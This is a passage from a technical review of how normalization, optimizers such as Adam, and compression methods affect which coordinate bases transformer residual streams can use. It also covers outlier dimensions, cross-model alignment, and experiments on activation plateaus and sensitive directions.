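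In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) proves the general version. If every two coordinates have different gains in at least one normalization, the only orthogonal matrices that meet the requirement are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. There are $2^d\,d!$ of them, a finite number, so the 294,528 free dimensions fall to zero. Two coordinates could still mix if they had the same gain in every normalization. Sweeney looked for such pairs in five public models from the Llama 3.2, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families. In a single normalization, up to 345 of 2,048 coordinates had the same gain, but no two coordinates had the same gain in all of a model's 33 to 65 normalizations.

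Moving coordinate-based data between models requires the correct signs as well as the correct order. Sweeney trained an adapter, a small set of changes to the weights, for Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify the sentiment of sentences, and it reached an accuracy of 0.945. Sweeney then applied a known random signed permutation to the base model and transferred the adapter to the result. Accuracy was 0.944 when the transfer used the correct reordering and signs, but 0.523 when it left out the sign flips, about the same as without any adapter (0.525). The two base models were the same network in different coordinates, so the test confirms the algebra but doesn't show that separately trained models correspond in this way.

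Sweeney's requirement is stricter than preserving the function. We can keep the gains exactly as they are, rotate the stream by any $Q$, and use the reader

$$R' = RDQ^TD^{-1}$$

as long as no gain is zero. Then $R'DQx = RDx$, and the rotation doesn't change the length, so the layer receives the same numbers as before. Sweeney accordingly describes the theorem as a result about a given form of the weights, not about what a network's inputs and outputs determine.

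### Mean subtraction in LayerNorm

Because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, no reader receives the part of $x$ along (1, 1, …, 1). LayerNorm therefore singles out this direction, but only by discarding it, so a stream of width 768 has 767 usable dimensions.

Mean subtraction is compatible with reordering the coordinates but not with flipping only some of their signs. The vector (3, 1, −1) has mean 1, so subtracting the mean gives (2, 0, −2), and then flipping the last sign gives (2, 0, 2). If we flip the last sign first, we get (3, 1, 1), which has mean 5/3 and becomes (1.33, −0.67, −0.67) after subtraction. Sweeney finds that LayerNorm with explicit gains allows only reorderings and a flip of all signs at once. In GPT-2, flipping signs independently changed some logits by more than 100, while permitted changes of basis changed no logit by more than 0.00013 in any of seven models.

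Ashkboos and colleagues show how to absorb LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the weights, by subtracting the mean from every embedding vector and from everything later layers write. The stream then always has mean zero, so LayerNorm has nothing to subtract and acts as RMSNorm. Once the gains are folded in too, every rotation is again a free change of basis.

| Form of the network | Allowed changes of basis | Free dimensions for d = 768 |
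|---|---|---|
| No normalization | any invertible matrix | 589,824 |
| No normalization, tied embeddings | rotations and reflections | 294,528 |
| RMSNorm, folded gains | rotations, reflections, uniform scaling | 294,529 |
| RMSNorm, rotating with explicit gains | signed permutations, uniform scaling | 1 |
| LayerNorm, rotating with explicit gains | reorderings, one common sign, uniform scaling | 1 |

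### Restrictions that disappear when we rewrite the weights

A model computes the same outputs, attention weights and neuron activations on every input whether its gains are explicit or folded into the weights. Only the explicit form restricts changes of basis to signed permutations, so the restriction comes from how the weights are stored, not from the computation. The restriction from tied embeddings also comes from storage, since we can store two copies of the shared matrix and change them separately.

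Unlike the gains, division by the length is nonlinear, so it cannot be absorbed into the matrices. Every equivalent network has to divide by the same quantity, though a change of basis may turn the sum of squares under the root into an expression such as $2y_1^2 - 6y_1y_2 + 5y_2^2$. The computation therefore depends on the inner product but not on the axes along which the gains act.

The stored form can still influence training, because the optimizer adjusts the stored numbers. A separate gain for each coordinate might give a model preferred axes that its function doesn't require.

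### Rotating models to compress them

Engineers use the rotations to make models smaller. SliceGPT rotates the stream onto its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, and deletes the least important ones. The rotation changes no output, so any loss comes from the deletion. Removing 25% of Llama 2 70B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 3.32 to 4.60, and the model kept 96% of its average score on five standard tasks. When Ashkboos and colleagues instead deleted the matrix columns with the smallest norms, perplexity rose into the thousands after they had deleted a few.

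They had planned to use a single rotation but found that the principal components differed too much between blocks. They therefore gave each block its own rotation and added a matrix to the skip connection to convert from one basis to the next.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses a single rotation to help store activations and weights with 4 bits per number. Four bits distinguish only 16 levels. If one coordinate is 8 and the others are near zero, the levels lie about 1 apart and the small numbers round to zero. *QuaRot* folds the gains and then rotates the stream with a randomized Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size. In four dimensions, such a matrix turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into four numbers of size 4. In Llama 2 7B, the rotation removed the very large coordinates. The 4-bit version of the 70B model kept 99% of the original's score on standard tasks.

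The method also confirms which rotations are free. The model's weights completely absorb the rotation of the residual stream. To rotate the MLP's hidden layer, Ashkboos and colleagues had to add an operation after the activation function and run it on every token, because no change to the input matrix has the same effect. Queries and keys with rotary embeddings also needed an extra operation.

Networks that are equivalent in exact arithmetic no longer perform equally well after rounding. *DFRot* (2024) reports that Hadamard rotations work better than random ones and that later methods learn the rotation.

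The free rotation also makes some of the information in a weight file redundant. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) uses this redundancy to shrink the files of SliceGPT models by another 3–5%. The paper says that standard transformers lack these symmetries because of their skip connections. This is true of separate rotations for each block, but the whole stream can still be rotated. Using that symmetry would save little in GPT-2 small, because the rotation is specified by 294,528 numbers, about 0.25% of the number of weights.

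### Matching separately trained models

If two separately trained networks store similar computations in different bases, changing one network's basis to match the other's should make their weights more alike. Theus and colleagues test this by mixing the weights of two networks in different proportions. They measure the loss barrier, which is how far the mixed network's loss rises above the average of the two networks' losses, weighted in the same proportions. Before mixing, they reorder one network's neurons and heads and rotate its residual stream, using a rotation learned by minimizing the loss of the mixed networks.

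| Change to the stream before mixing | Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | Small GPT-2-style models |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Reordering only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Reorderings are a special case of orthogonal matrices, so the full set of orthogonal matrices should do at least as well, and the informative result is the size of the gap. Rotation preserves each network's function, so it can't improve either network by itself. It must have brought the two sets of weights into better agreement. All these models were small, and the language models kept a barrier even after rotation.

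Theus and colleagues also report that a rotation fitted directly to the weights turns different planes by angles spread evenly over the circle, and they conclude that the rotation is largely arbitrary. But a permutation that moves all coordinates in one long cycle also has evenly spread angles, so the barriers are better evidence than the angles that the networks use different mixtures of coordinates.

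Sweeney compared two larger models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from separate pretraining runs. On new text, using the best signed permutation to predict one model's activations from the other's was less accurate than guessing a constant. A rotation explained 15% of the variance and a general linear map 47%. The figure for rotations is probably too low, because Sweeney first rescaled each coordinate to the same variance, which would distort even an exact rotation. But even the general map left more than half of the variance unexplained, so the two models' activations differ by more than a change of basis.

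### Training a model to do without normalization

Experiments can test how much a language model needs this inner product. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the standard deviation that LayerNorm computes for each token with a fixed average, which makes normalization linear. Doing this everywhere at once in GPT-2 small damaged the model beyond repair, even though the standard deviation usually varies little between tokens. It is much larger only at the first token of a text and at the marker that separates texts.

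Heimersheim succeeded by removing the normalizations one after another, with some fine-tuning after each step. He first removed those before the MLPs, then those before the queries and keys, and later the more sensitive ones before the values. The unusual tokens had their own constant until near the end. After about 500 million tokens of fine-tuning, the model reached a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for an equally fine-tuned model with LayerNorm. On a second dataset the gap was 0.05, which Heimersheim estimates is equivalent to a difference of about a fifth in the model's parameter count.

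The result also holds for larger GPT-2 models. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reports that Baroni and colleagues (2025) also removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models with only a small increase in loss. The paper compares those models with ones produced by its own method, which keeps the final normalization, and finds losses in the same range for all four sizes of GPT-2.

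All layers share one matrix $A$, so even if the final normalization is the only one left, its division by the length restricts the entire stream to rotations and uniform scaling. Removing this division too allows any invertible $A$, provided that the model stores the embedding and unembedding separately.

Heimersheim concludes that LayerNorm doesn't play an important role in language modelling, and that researchers probably miss little by following the common practice of treating it as linear. The first conclusion has better support than the second. A model can perform nearly as well without the inner product, but removing all the normalizations at once from the original GPT-2 breaks it, so its computation depends on vector lengths. Heimersheim also says it is unknown whether findings about the modified model apply to the original.

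## Why trained models favour some coordinate axes anyway

Once its normalisation gains are folded into its weights, a transformer computes the same function after any rotation of its residual stream, so it doesn't need particular coordinate axes. Yet in trained language models, the same few coordinates have far larger values than the rest on every input. Tim Dettmers, who drew attention to these coordinates, found values up to 20 times larger than in any other coordinate. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, each would contribute only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its strength to any one coordinate, or 3% in a stream of width 1,280. A very strong feature would then raise many coordinates slightly instead of producing a spike in one.

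### Outlier dimensions and kurtosis

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model with a residual stream of width 1,280. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its absolute value exceeded 6 anywhere in a test batch of 128 texts, each 1,024 tokens long. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions, and the outliers grew with depth.

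Because the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also measured the kurtosis of each stream vector,

$$\frac{\tfrac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\tfrac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the coordinates. The fourth power gives a few large coordinates a great deal of weight. One coordinate of 20 among 1,279 draws from a standard normal distribution raises the kurtosis from about 3 to about 74.

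The neutral value is 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, because random feature directions would make the stream's coordinates normally distributed. One can draw a random direction by drawing each coordinate independently from the same normal distribution and rescaling the result. If every feature has such a direction, the stream is a sum of multiples of these vectors, and multiples and sums of normal variables are also normal.

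In the trained model, the average kurtosis was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the same activations, it fell to almost exactly 3. A value above 3 means that the axes are special, but a value of 3 doesn't rule out special axes, because they could carry features with normally distributed strengths. Elhage and colleagues consider this unlikely because they expect most features to be absent most of the time.

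### Normalization and rounding errors as suspects

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause, since its mean subtraction and its gains both depend on the choice of coordinate axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with an RMSNorm that has a single learned scale for all coordinates. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

Rounding error was another possible cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small number's digits. A network might therefore benefit from keeping features of very different sizes in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the trained model's residual stream and adjusted every reader and writer to compensate. The loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, rose on average by much less than it varies between training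 runs with different random seeds.

Rounding could still matter during training, so the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. With a rotation $Q$, a reader computes $RQx$ and a writer adds $Q^TWh$. Training adjusts $R$ and $W$ but not $Q$. The first model used the same $Q$ everywhere, and the second used a different one for each reader and writer. Both can compute the same functions as an ordinary transformer, and both reached about the same loss.

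| Model | Kurtosis of the stream $x$ | Kurtosis of $Qx$, just before the MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | far above 3 | (no $Q$) |
| One shared rotation | about 3 | far above 3 |
| Independent rotations | about 3 | slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

The outliers follow the coordinates in which the layers store their weights, even when the stream uses different ones. They almost disappear when every reader and writer has its own coordinates, so Elhage and colleagues infer that the layers produce them jointly. The researchers tentatively attribute the outliers to the optimizer Adam, the strongest remaining candidate among the parts of training that depend on the coordinates in which weights are stored, but they don't rule out an unknown mechanism.

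### How training breaks the symmetry

The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights. The gradient lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. Suppose the reader (3, −1) receives the stream vector (2, 1), so its reading is 5, and the loss rises by 1 for each unit of the reading. The reader's gradient is then (2, 1). A step of size 0.1 changes the reader to (2.8, −1.1), which lowers the reading to 4.5.

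Now re-base the network by the matrix $A$ with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The reader becomes (4, −5), and both the stream vector and the gradient become (5, 3). The same step changes the reader to (3.5, −5.3), which gives a reading of 1.6. The two networks computed the same function before the step but no longer do. If $G$ is the original gradient and $\eta$ the step size, converting the re-based network's new reader back to the old coordinates gives

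$$R - \eta\, G A^T A \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad R - \eta\, G.$$

The two agree for every gradient only if $A^TA$ is the identity, that is, if $A$ is in O(d). In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues objected on these grounds to similarity measures that are unchanged by all invertible linear maps, because gradient descent isn't invariant to such maps, even if a later layer could undo them.

The objection limits the third premise of the invariance argument. Any matrices of the right shapes still make a possible network, but training isn't equally likely to produce all equivalent networks. If the starting weights come from a normal distribution and the network has no separate gains, SGD is as likely to produce a given network as any rotated version of it, but this doesn't hold for other changes of basis. Training with SGD therefore depends on the inner product of the stored coordinates, as normalization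 does, but not on the axes.

Adam depends on the axes as well. For each weight $\theta_i$, it keeps a running average $m_i$ of the gradient and a running average $v_i$ of the squared gradient, and it changes the weight by

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. On the first step, the fraction is almost exactly 1 or −1, so every weight with a nonzero gradient changes by the same amount. A gradient of (2, 1) produces a step along −(1, 1). If we rotate the network by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.71, 2.12), and Adam again steps along −(1, 1), which is −(1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. The original network changes both weights equally, while the rotated one changes only the first.

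Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, measured a consequence of this in small residual networks without activation functions. The weights of these networks can be changed together in many ways that leave the network's function the same, so the gradient has no component in those directions. Adam still moved the weights in those directions, and this movement accounted for 38–86% of the length of its updates.

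A two-dimensional case shows how this can happen. Suppose one layer writes $w = (1, 3)$, a later layer reads with $r = (2, 1)$, and training should increase their dot product, which is 5. Turning both vectors by the same angle leaves the dot product unchanged. When we add a small multiple of $\delta$ to a vector $v$, the quantity $v_1\delta_2 - v_2\delta_1$ measures how much $v$ turns, weighted by its squared length. Gradient descent moves $r$ along $w$ and $w$ along $r$, so this quantity is 5 for $r$ and −5 for $w$, and the turns cancel. Adam's first step moves both vectors along $(1, 1)$, so the quantity is 1 for $r$ and −2 for $w$, and some turning remains.

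This explains how Adam can move a network between equivalent bases, but not why a few coordinates become so large. The networks without activation functions also have more freedom than a transformer, whose layers must all share one change of basis.

### Training with other optimizers

If Adam causes the outliers, they should disappear with an optimizer whose updates don't depend on the choice of coordinate axes. They do in a 12-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of its activations rises above 100 with Adam but stays near zero using SGD with momentum, although SGD takes about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making activations easier to store with few bits, cites a contrast of this kind and evidence that fewer outliers form when Adam adapts its steps less to each weight.

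In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of Adam's axes from the effect of its scaling. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the resulting step back. The weights stay in their ordinary coordinates.

The table shows results for GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters and a single-scale RMSNorm. All use a modified attention softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator, which lets a head attend to nothing. With the ordinary softmax, heads put much of their attention on the first token, which is also where the most extreme outliers occur.

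| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432 |
| RMSProp (scaling without averaged gradients) | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as many steps | 25.3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times as many steps | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 44 |

OrthoAdam is the cleanest comparison because it trains about as fast as Adam and differs only in the axes along which it scales the steps. Combining it with the modified softmax also worked in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Kurtosis on tokens after the first was 3.0, compared with 352 in a standard model of that size, and perplexity was almost the same.

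However, Adam isn't the only possible cause. Kaul and colleagues measured a kurtosis of 381 when they used OrthoAdam with a separate gain for each coordinate, compared with 230 for Adam with the same gains. Either Adam or the gains alone may be enough to create special axes, which is compatible with the finding that outliers persist without the gains.

With the ordinary softmax, the kurtosis also rose again, to 323. This is harder to explain, because the attention softmax acts on token positions and treats all stream coordinates alike. A model of the same size, trained for longer with OrthoAdam and the ordinary softmax, had a kurtosis of 446 at the first token and only 20 elsewhere. Something else in training must still have distinguished the axes, but it's unclear what.

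Newer optimizers offer another way to test the explanation. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, show that several of them, in simplified form, also work in rotated coordinates. Their updates have the form

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, R\, f(R^T G),$$

where $f$ is a rule similar to Adam's and $R$ is now a rotation computed from the gradient $G$. One of these optimizers is Muon. If the gradient has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^T$, simplified Muon steps along $-UV^T$, which gives all the singular directions equal weight. Rotating the stream by $Q$ turns a writer's gradient into $QU\Sigma V^T$ and the step into $-QUV^T$, which is just the rotated version of the old step. The same holds for readers.

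Simplified Muon therefore has no preferred axes in the stream, so we should expect fewer outlier dimensions in models trained with it. This prediction is less certain for Muon in practice, because people often train the embedding and unembedding with Adam-style updates. These matrices write to and read from the stream, so their updates could still give it preferred axes.

ARO chooses a rotation to suit the rule $f$ and can also train the embeddings. In tests on models with up to 8 billion active parameters, it was 1.3 to 1.35 times as efficient as AdamW, a common version of Adam, and 1.1 to 1.15 times as efficient as Muon. Gong and colleagues attribute much of the gain of such optimizers to the rotation itself. If they are right, the stored axes aren't a particularly good choice for training. We would still need to measure the kurtosis to know whether the outliers are gone, because faster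 training doesn't show that.

### Do separately trained models share axes?

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared one Pythia-70m model with each of eight others at seven depths. The nine models have a stream of width 512 and started from different random weights. For each comparison, McCann computed the orthogonal matrix $R$ that best maps one set of activations to the other. McCann reports that the models differ by much more than the order and signs of their coordinates, which would be the main differences between models with the same features if training placed each feature on its own axis.

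The average distance between $R$ and the identity matrix $I$, the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries, was 31.99. A random rotation would give about 32.00. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because

$$\lVert R - I\rVert^2 = 2d - 2\,\text{tr}(R),$$

where $\text{tr}(R)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The result shows only that this sum is close to zero. A random reordering leaves about one coordinate in place, which gives a distance of 31.97. McCann also found that $R$ turns different planes by evenly spread angles, but some reorderings do this too.

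The distance from $R$ to the nearest reordering is more informative. It was 29.6, which McCann says is expected for a random rotation. If $R$ were a reordering with random sign flips, the distance would be about 22.6, since about half the coordinates could still match. The models therefore don't share a full set of axes. They could still share a few, because three exact matches would reduce the distance by only about 0.1, so the result is compatible with each model having a few outlier dimensions.

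McCann claims that the models compute the same function in randomly rotated bases. In most layers, a sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant would. After a rotation aligned the two models' activations, it explained 85–99% of the variance. But in a smaller network that McCann trained on matching brackets, an autoencoder also explained 94–98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Good reconstruction may therefore show only that the rotation aligned the covariances. McCann also compared how strongly individual dictionary entries responded to the same text in two Pythia models. The rotation raised the average correlation from nearly zero to only 0.25–0.44.

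Another result doesn't fit the claim at all. McCann trained separate autoencoders on the different models, and without any rotation, the best matches between their dictionary entries had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 in the intermediate layers. After a random rotation, an entry's best match among 4,096 others should have a similarity of about 0.16. McCann explains this by saying that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates, but rotating the stream would rotate both. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random dictionary and many entries hardly changed during training.

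McCann, an independent researcher, is the paper's only author. The models are tiny compared with current ones, and McCann lists testing on models with more than 10 billion parameters as still open.

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, aligned two 125-million-parameter models from different seeds by their unembeddings and similarly found that the directions for the same concepts in their earlier layers were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions. Oskin also drew a random basis before training and added a loss term that pushed the average product of any two different coordinates in this basis toward zero. The models adopted the chosen basis in these layers and did equally well on later tests, so researchers can pick the preferred basis in advance with no apparent loss of performance.

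### Can single coordinates still be readable?

Nalagatla, in *Bag of Dims*, claims that the stored coordinates are already a good basis for reading features. For each of 175 categories, such as animals or emotions, Nalagatla took 50 example tokens and looked for coordinates whose sign alone separates them from the rest of the vocabulary. The measure is AUC, the probability that a random member of the category scores higher than a random non-member, with ties counted as half. In four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the best single coordinate reached an average AUC of 0.77 to 0.84, and counting matching signs across many coordinates reached 0.975 to 0.993.

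Counting signs would probably work in a random basis too. On average, two vectors at an angle of $\theta$ degrees would have the same sign in a fraction $1 - \theta/180$ of their coordinates. That is two thirds for vectors 60 degrees apart and one half for perpendicular ones. With 2,560 coordinates, as in two of the models, the fraction typically varies by about one percentage point, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. The high scores therefore show that tokens in a category have similar stream vectors, but not that the axes are special.

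The scores for single coordinates come closer to supporting the claim, but each is the highest of several thousand. Even if a category's direction were random, the largest of its 2,560 coordinates would be about three and a half times the typical size. Nalagatla's controls use random sets of tokens, shuffled signs and untrained networks. The tokens in a random set have little in common in any basis, so they can't show how much a real category's score depends on the axes. Measuring that would require rotating the hidden states at random and repeating the search, as Elhage and colleagues did with kurtosis.

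Nalagatla's interventions also suggest that the directions spread over many coordinates. At a late layer, flipping the signs of all the coordinates selected for a category lowered the average score of that category's tokens by 5 to 24 in 18 of 20 tests. Flipping a single coordinate had no effect, and it took about 200 to 500 flips to produce one. The coordinates selected for a category also overlapped no more than expected by chance between distant layers, even though the skip connection carries each coordinate forward unchanged.

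The findings of Nalagatla and McCann can therefore both be true. If two models differ by a random rotation, one can still read categories from the signs of each model's coordinates, though the sign patterns will differ. The findings would conflict if each coordinate represented one concept and the models had the same concepts, because reordering and flipping the signs of coordinates would then be enough to match the models. Nalagatla doesn't show that these conditions hold, and the two papers study different models.

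### A large component along an axis

In an outlier dimension, the residual stream has a large component in some direction, and that direction is a coordinate axis. Rotating a trained model's coordinates changes only the alignment with the axis, and the model works equally well afterward. The alignment therefore doesn't show that later layers work better when the direction is an axis. It is evidence about how the network was trained and parameterized, including the optimizer and any separate gains for each coordinate.

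The large component may still matter to those layers. *S2D* argues that the main directions carry meaning but that their extreme size is an artifact of the optimizer. However, the kurtosis results it cites can't distinguish a component that has shrunk from one that has spread over many coordinates. In Kaul and colleagues' experiments, OrthoAdam reduced the largest value from 432 to 44. That drop doesn't show that the component shrank, because a component of length 432 spread evenly over a stream of width 768 would add only about 16 to each coordinate. Testing whether later layers depend on the component requires changing it while keeping those layers' weights fixed.

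## Measuring how strongly later layers single out directions

To find out whether later layers depend on a direction, researchers keep a model's weights fixed, change the residual stream at one layer and measure the effects downstream. Unlike a change of basis, which only changes the coordinates used to describe an activation, this intervention changes the activation itself. A step along one direction often has a much larger effect than an equally long step along another. This doesn't show that the network uses the first direction as a unit of computation, because a purely linear network would also respond more to some directions than to others.

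### What sensitivity can show

Let $G(x)$ be one output of the later layers, such as a token's score, as a function of the stream vector $x$. For a small step $\delta$, the Taylor expansion is

$$G(x+\delta) \approx G(x) + g\,\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^T H\,\delta,$$

where the row $g$ lists the first derivatives and $H$ is the Hessian, which for a single MLP is a weighted sum with one matrix per neuron.

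The first-order term is a linear reading of the step $\delta$, so it doesn't distinguish between dictionaries that reproduce $\delta$. If $g$ is the row (3, −1), the unit step with the largest effect is about (0.95, −0.32), which is parallel to $g$ and has an effect of 3.16. A search for the most sensitive direction would return this vector whichever direction earlier layers write along.

Most experiments measure how far a whole vector in a later layer moves. If $J$ is the matrix of that vector's first derivatives, the squared distance is approximately

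$$\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 = \delta^T J^T J\,\delta.$$

This measure is quadratic in the step, even if the network is linear. It can single out at most $d$ perpendicular directions, the singular vectors of $J$, so it can't single out every entry of an overcomplete dictionary.

Thresholds can make neurons respond differently to pure directions and to mixtures of them. Suppose two neurons compute ReLU$(x_1 - 1)$ and ReLU$(x_2 - 1)$ and the stream starts at (0, 0). A step along either axis has no effect until its length exceeds 1, while a step along the diagonal has no effect until its length exceeds 1.41. If the neurons read the two diagonals instead, this pattern turns by 45 degrees, so the difference depends on what the neurons read. Derivatives at the starting point don't show this difference, because they are all zero there.

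Curvature also makes directions interact, so the effect of two steps together can differ from the sum of their separate effects by approximately $\delta_1^T H\,\delta_2$. If the output is $x_1x_2$ and the stream starts at zero, a step along either axis alone leaves the output unchanged, but steps along both change it. The detector for negated negative words in the bilinear transformer behaved much like this. A direction can therefore be part of a computation even if a step along it alone doesn't change the output.

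### Plateaus and stable regions

Trained models often respond very little to small changes in the stream vector. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) gradually moved the stream vector at an early layer and measured how far the vector in a late layer moved, as Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. The distance stayed small at first and then rose steeply. These flat stretches, called activation plateaus, surrounded vectors that the model had computed from text, but not random vectors with the same mean and covariance.

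Heimersheim and Mendel were testing a prediction about computation in superposition. If features overlap, the network has to suppress the interference between them before it builds up over many layers. Such error correction would show up as a plateau, but other kinds of robustness could produce one too.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found similar behaviour in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the stream vectors $A$ and $B$ that two prompts produce after the first layer, replaced $A$ with $A + \alpha(B - A)$, and increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. If the rest of the network were linear, the distance from the original output would grow in proportion to $\alpha$.

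For prompts with different meanings, the distance instead stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then levelled off. In one such pair, both prompts began with "The house at the end of the street was", but one ended in "very" and the other in "in". For prompts with similar meanings, the distance grew almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the stream contains stable regions, within which the output changes little. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from books, the jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. In models with random weights, the distance grew almost linearly.

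The regions seem to be much larger than the pieces on which a ReLU network is exactly linear. Along a path in Qwen2-0.5B that crossed only one visible boundary, hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign in the last layer alone, so the boundary is not the hyperplane of a single neuron. An MLP may exactly determine the hyperplane of one of its neurons, yet the stream can cross that hyperplane without visibly affecting the network's final output.

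The jumps are good evidence that the later layers together are nonlinear, but weak evidence about feature directions, because the path from $A$ to $B$ changes everything that differs between the two stream vectors. A jump shows where along the path the prediction changes, but not which part of the difference caused it.

### Dictionary directions against random directions

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that the steep rise comes sooner on the way to another real stream vector than to a random one. Giglemiani and colleagues repeated this comparison in GPT-2 small with 1,000 prompts, changing the stream at layer 1 in steps of length 0.5. They then added synthetic targets made from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary entries.

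| Target of the step | Average length at the steepest rise |
|---|---|
| Real stream vector | 20.6 |
| Random vector with matching mean and covariance | 26.2 |
| Synthetic, each active entry replaced by one that is active about as often | 24.8 |
| Synthetic, also matching cosine similarities to the strongest entry | 21.7 |

Giglemiani and colleagues infer that a real stream vector is more than a "bag" of dictionary entries, because how the active entries relate to one another also matters. Part of the improvement in the last row, however, arose because those targets were closer to the starting point. The gap between the two kinds of synthetic target narrowed when the step size was proportional to that distance. Both kinds also had weaker plateaus around them than real vectors did.

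*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found a flaw in the original comparison that also affects these experiments. A step from $x$ toward a target $t$ goes along $t - x$, so it removes $x$ while adding $t$. Lindsey had earlier found that removing an active feature changes the output much more than doubling it. Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference between two unrelated vectors, neither of which was $x$. This made the effect smaller, and it then hardly mattered whether the two vectors were real or random with matching covariance.

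They used this improved baseline to test dictionary entries in layer 6 of GPT-2 small. On about 2 million tokens, they moved the stream along entries that were inactive in the text and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. Entries from all the autoencoders had more effect than uniformly random directions. Against the covariance-matched baseline, the result depended on the type of autoencoder and on how many entries it uses at a time. Entries from autoencoders that use fewer at a time had larger effects.

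The directions found by end-to-end autoencoders had no stronger effects than those found by ordinary autoencoders. One might expect stronger effects, because researchers train end-to-end autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions as well as or instead of its activations. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the directions of one end-to-end type are spread more evenly over the space, which would make them more like uniformly random ones.

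The covariance makes such a difference because the stream varies a lot in some directions and very little in most others. A uniformly random step goes mostly in directions where the stream hardly varies on real text, and training does little to make later layers respond to those. The same baseline largely explains Gurnee's earlier finding that replacing a stream vector with its autoencoder reconstruction damages predictions much more than a uniformly random error of the same length. A covariance-matched error damages predictions by a similar amount to the reconstruction, though the match varies between layers.

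In GPT-2 small, dictionary directions therefore score higher than uniformly random directions, but not reliably higher than random directions with matching covariance. Even a reliable difference would not have ruled out the first-order explanation, because the readers could have larger entries for dictionary directions.

### Comparing directions with their mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, use a test that accounts for differences in sensitivity. They compare the effects of two directions with the effects of mixtures of the two. In their main experiment, they turn the stream vector at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B toward a direction without changing its length. They record the angle at which the median response in the second-to-last layer, taken over 30 short texts, crosses a threshold. They repeat this for a range of mixtures.

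Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the two parts of the step that reaches the threshold, each divided by the step that would be needed along that direction alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit

$$s_1^p + s_2^p = 1.$$

With $p = 2$, the response depends on a quadratic function of the step, which can't favour more than $d$ directions. With a larger $p$, an even mixture of two directions needs a longer step than either direction alone to produce the same response, after adjusting for how sensitive the response is to each. The two ReLU neurons from the earlier example correspond to an infinite $p$.

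The contrastive directions are averages of the differences between the stream vectors of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO, a method by Mack and Turner, searches for unit directions with the largest effect on later layers. The strictest control averages 30 differences between random pairs of stream vectors, so it reflects the covariance of real vectors, but the pairs have no concept in common. The last column below is calculated from the fitted equation for an even mixture.

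| Kind of direction | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Extra step for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder entries | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Differences of random pairs | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

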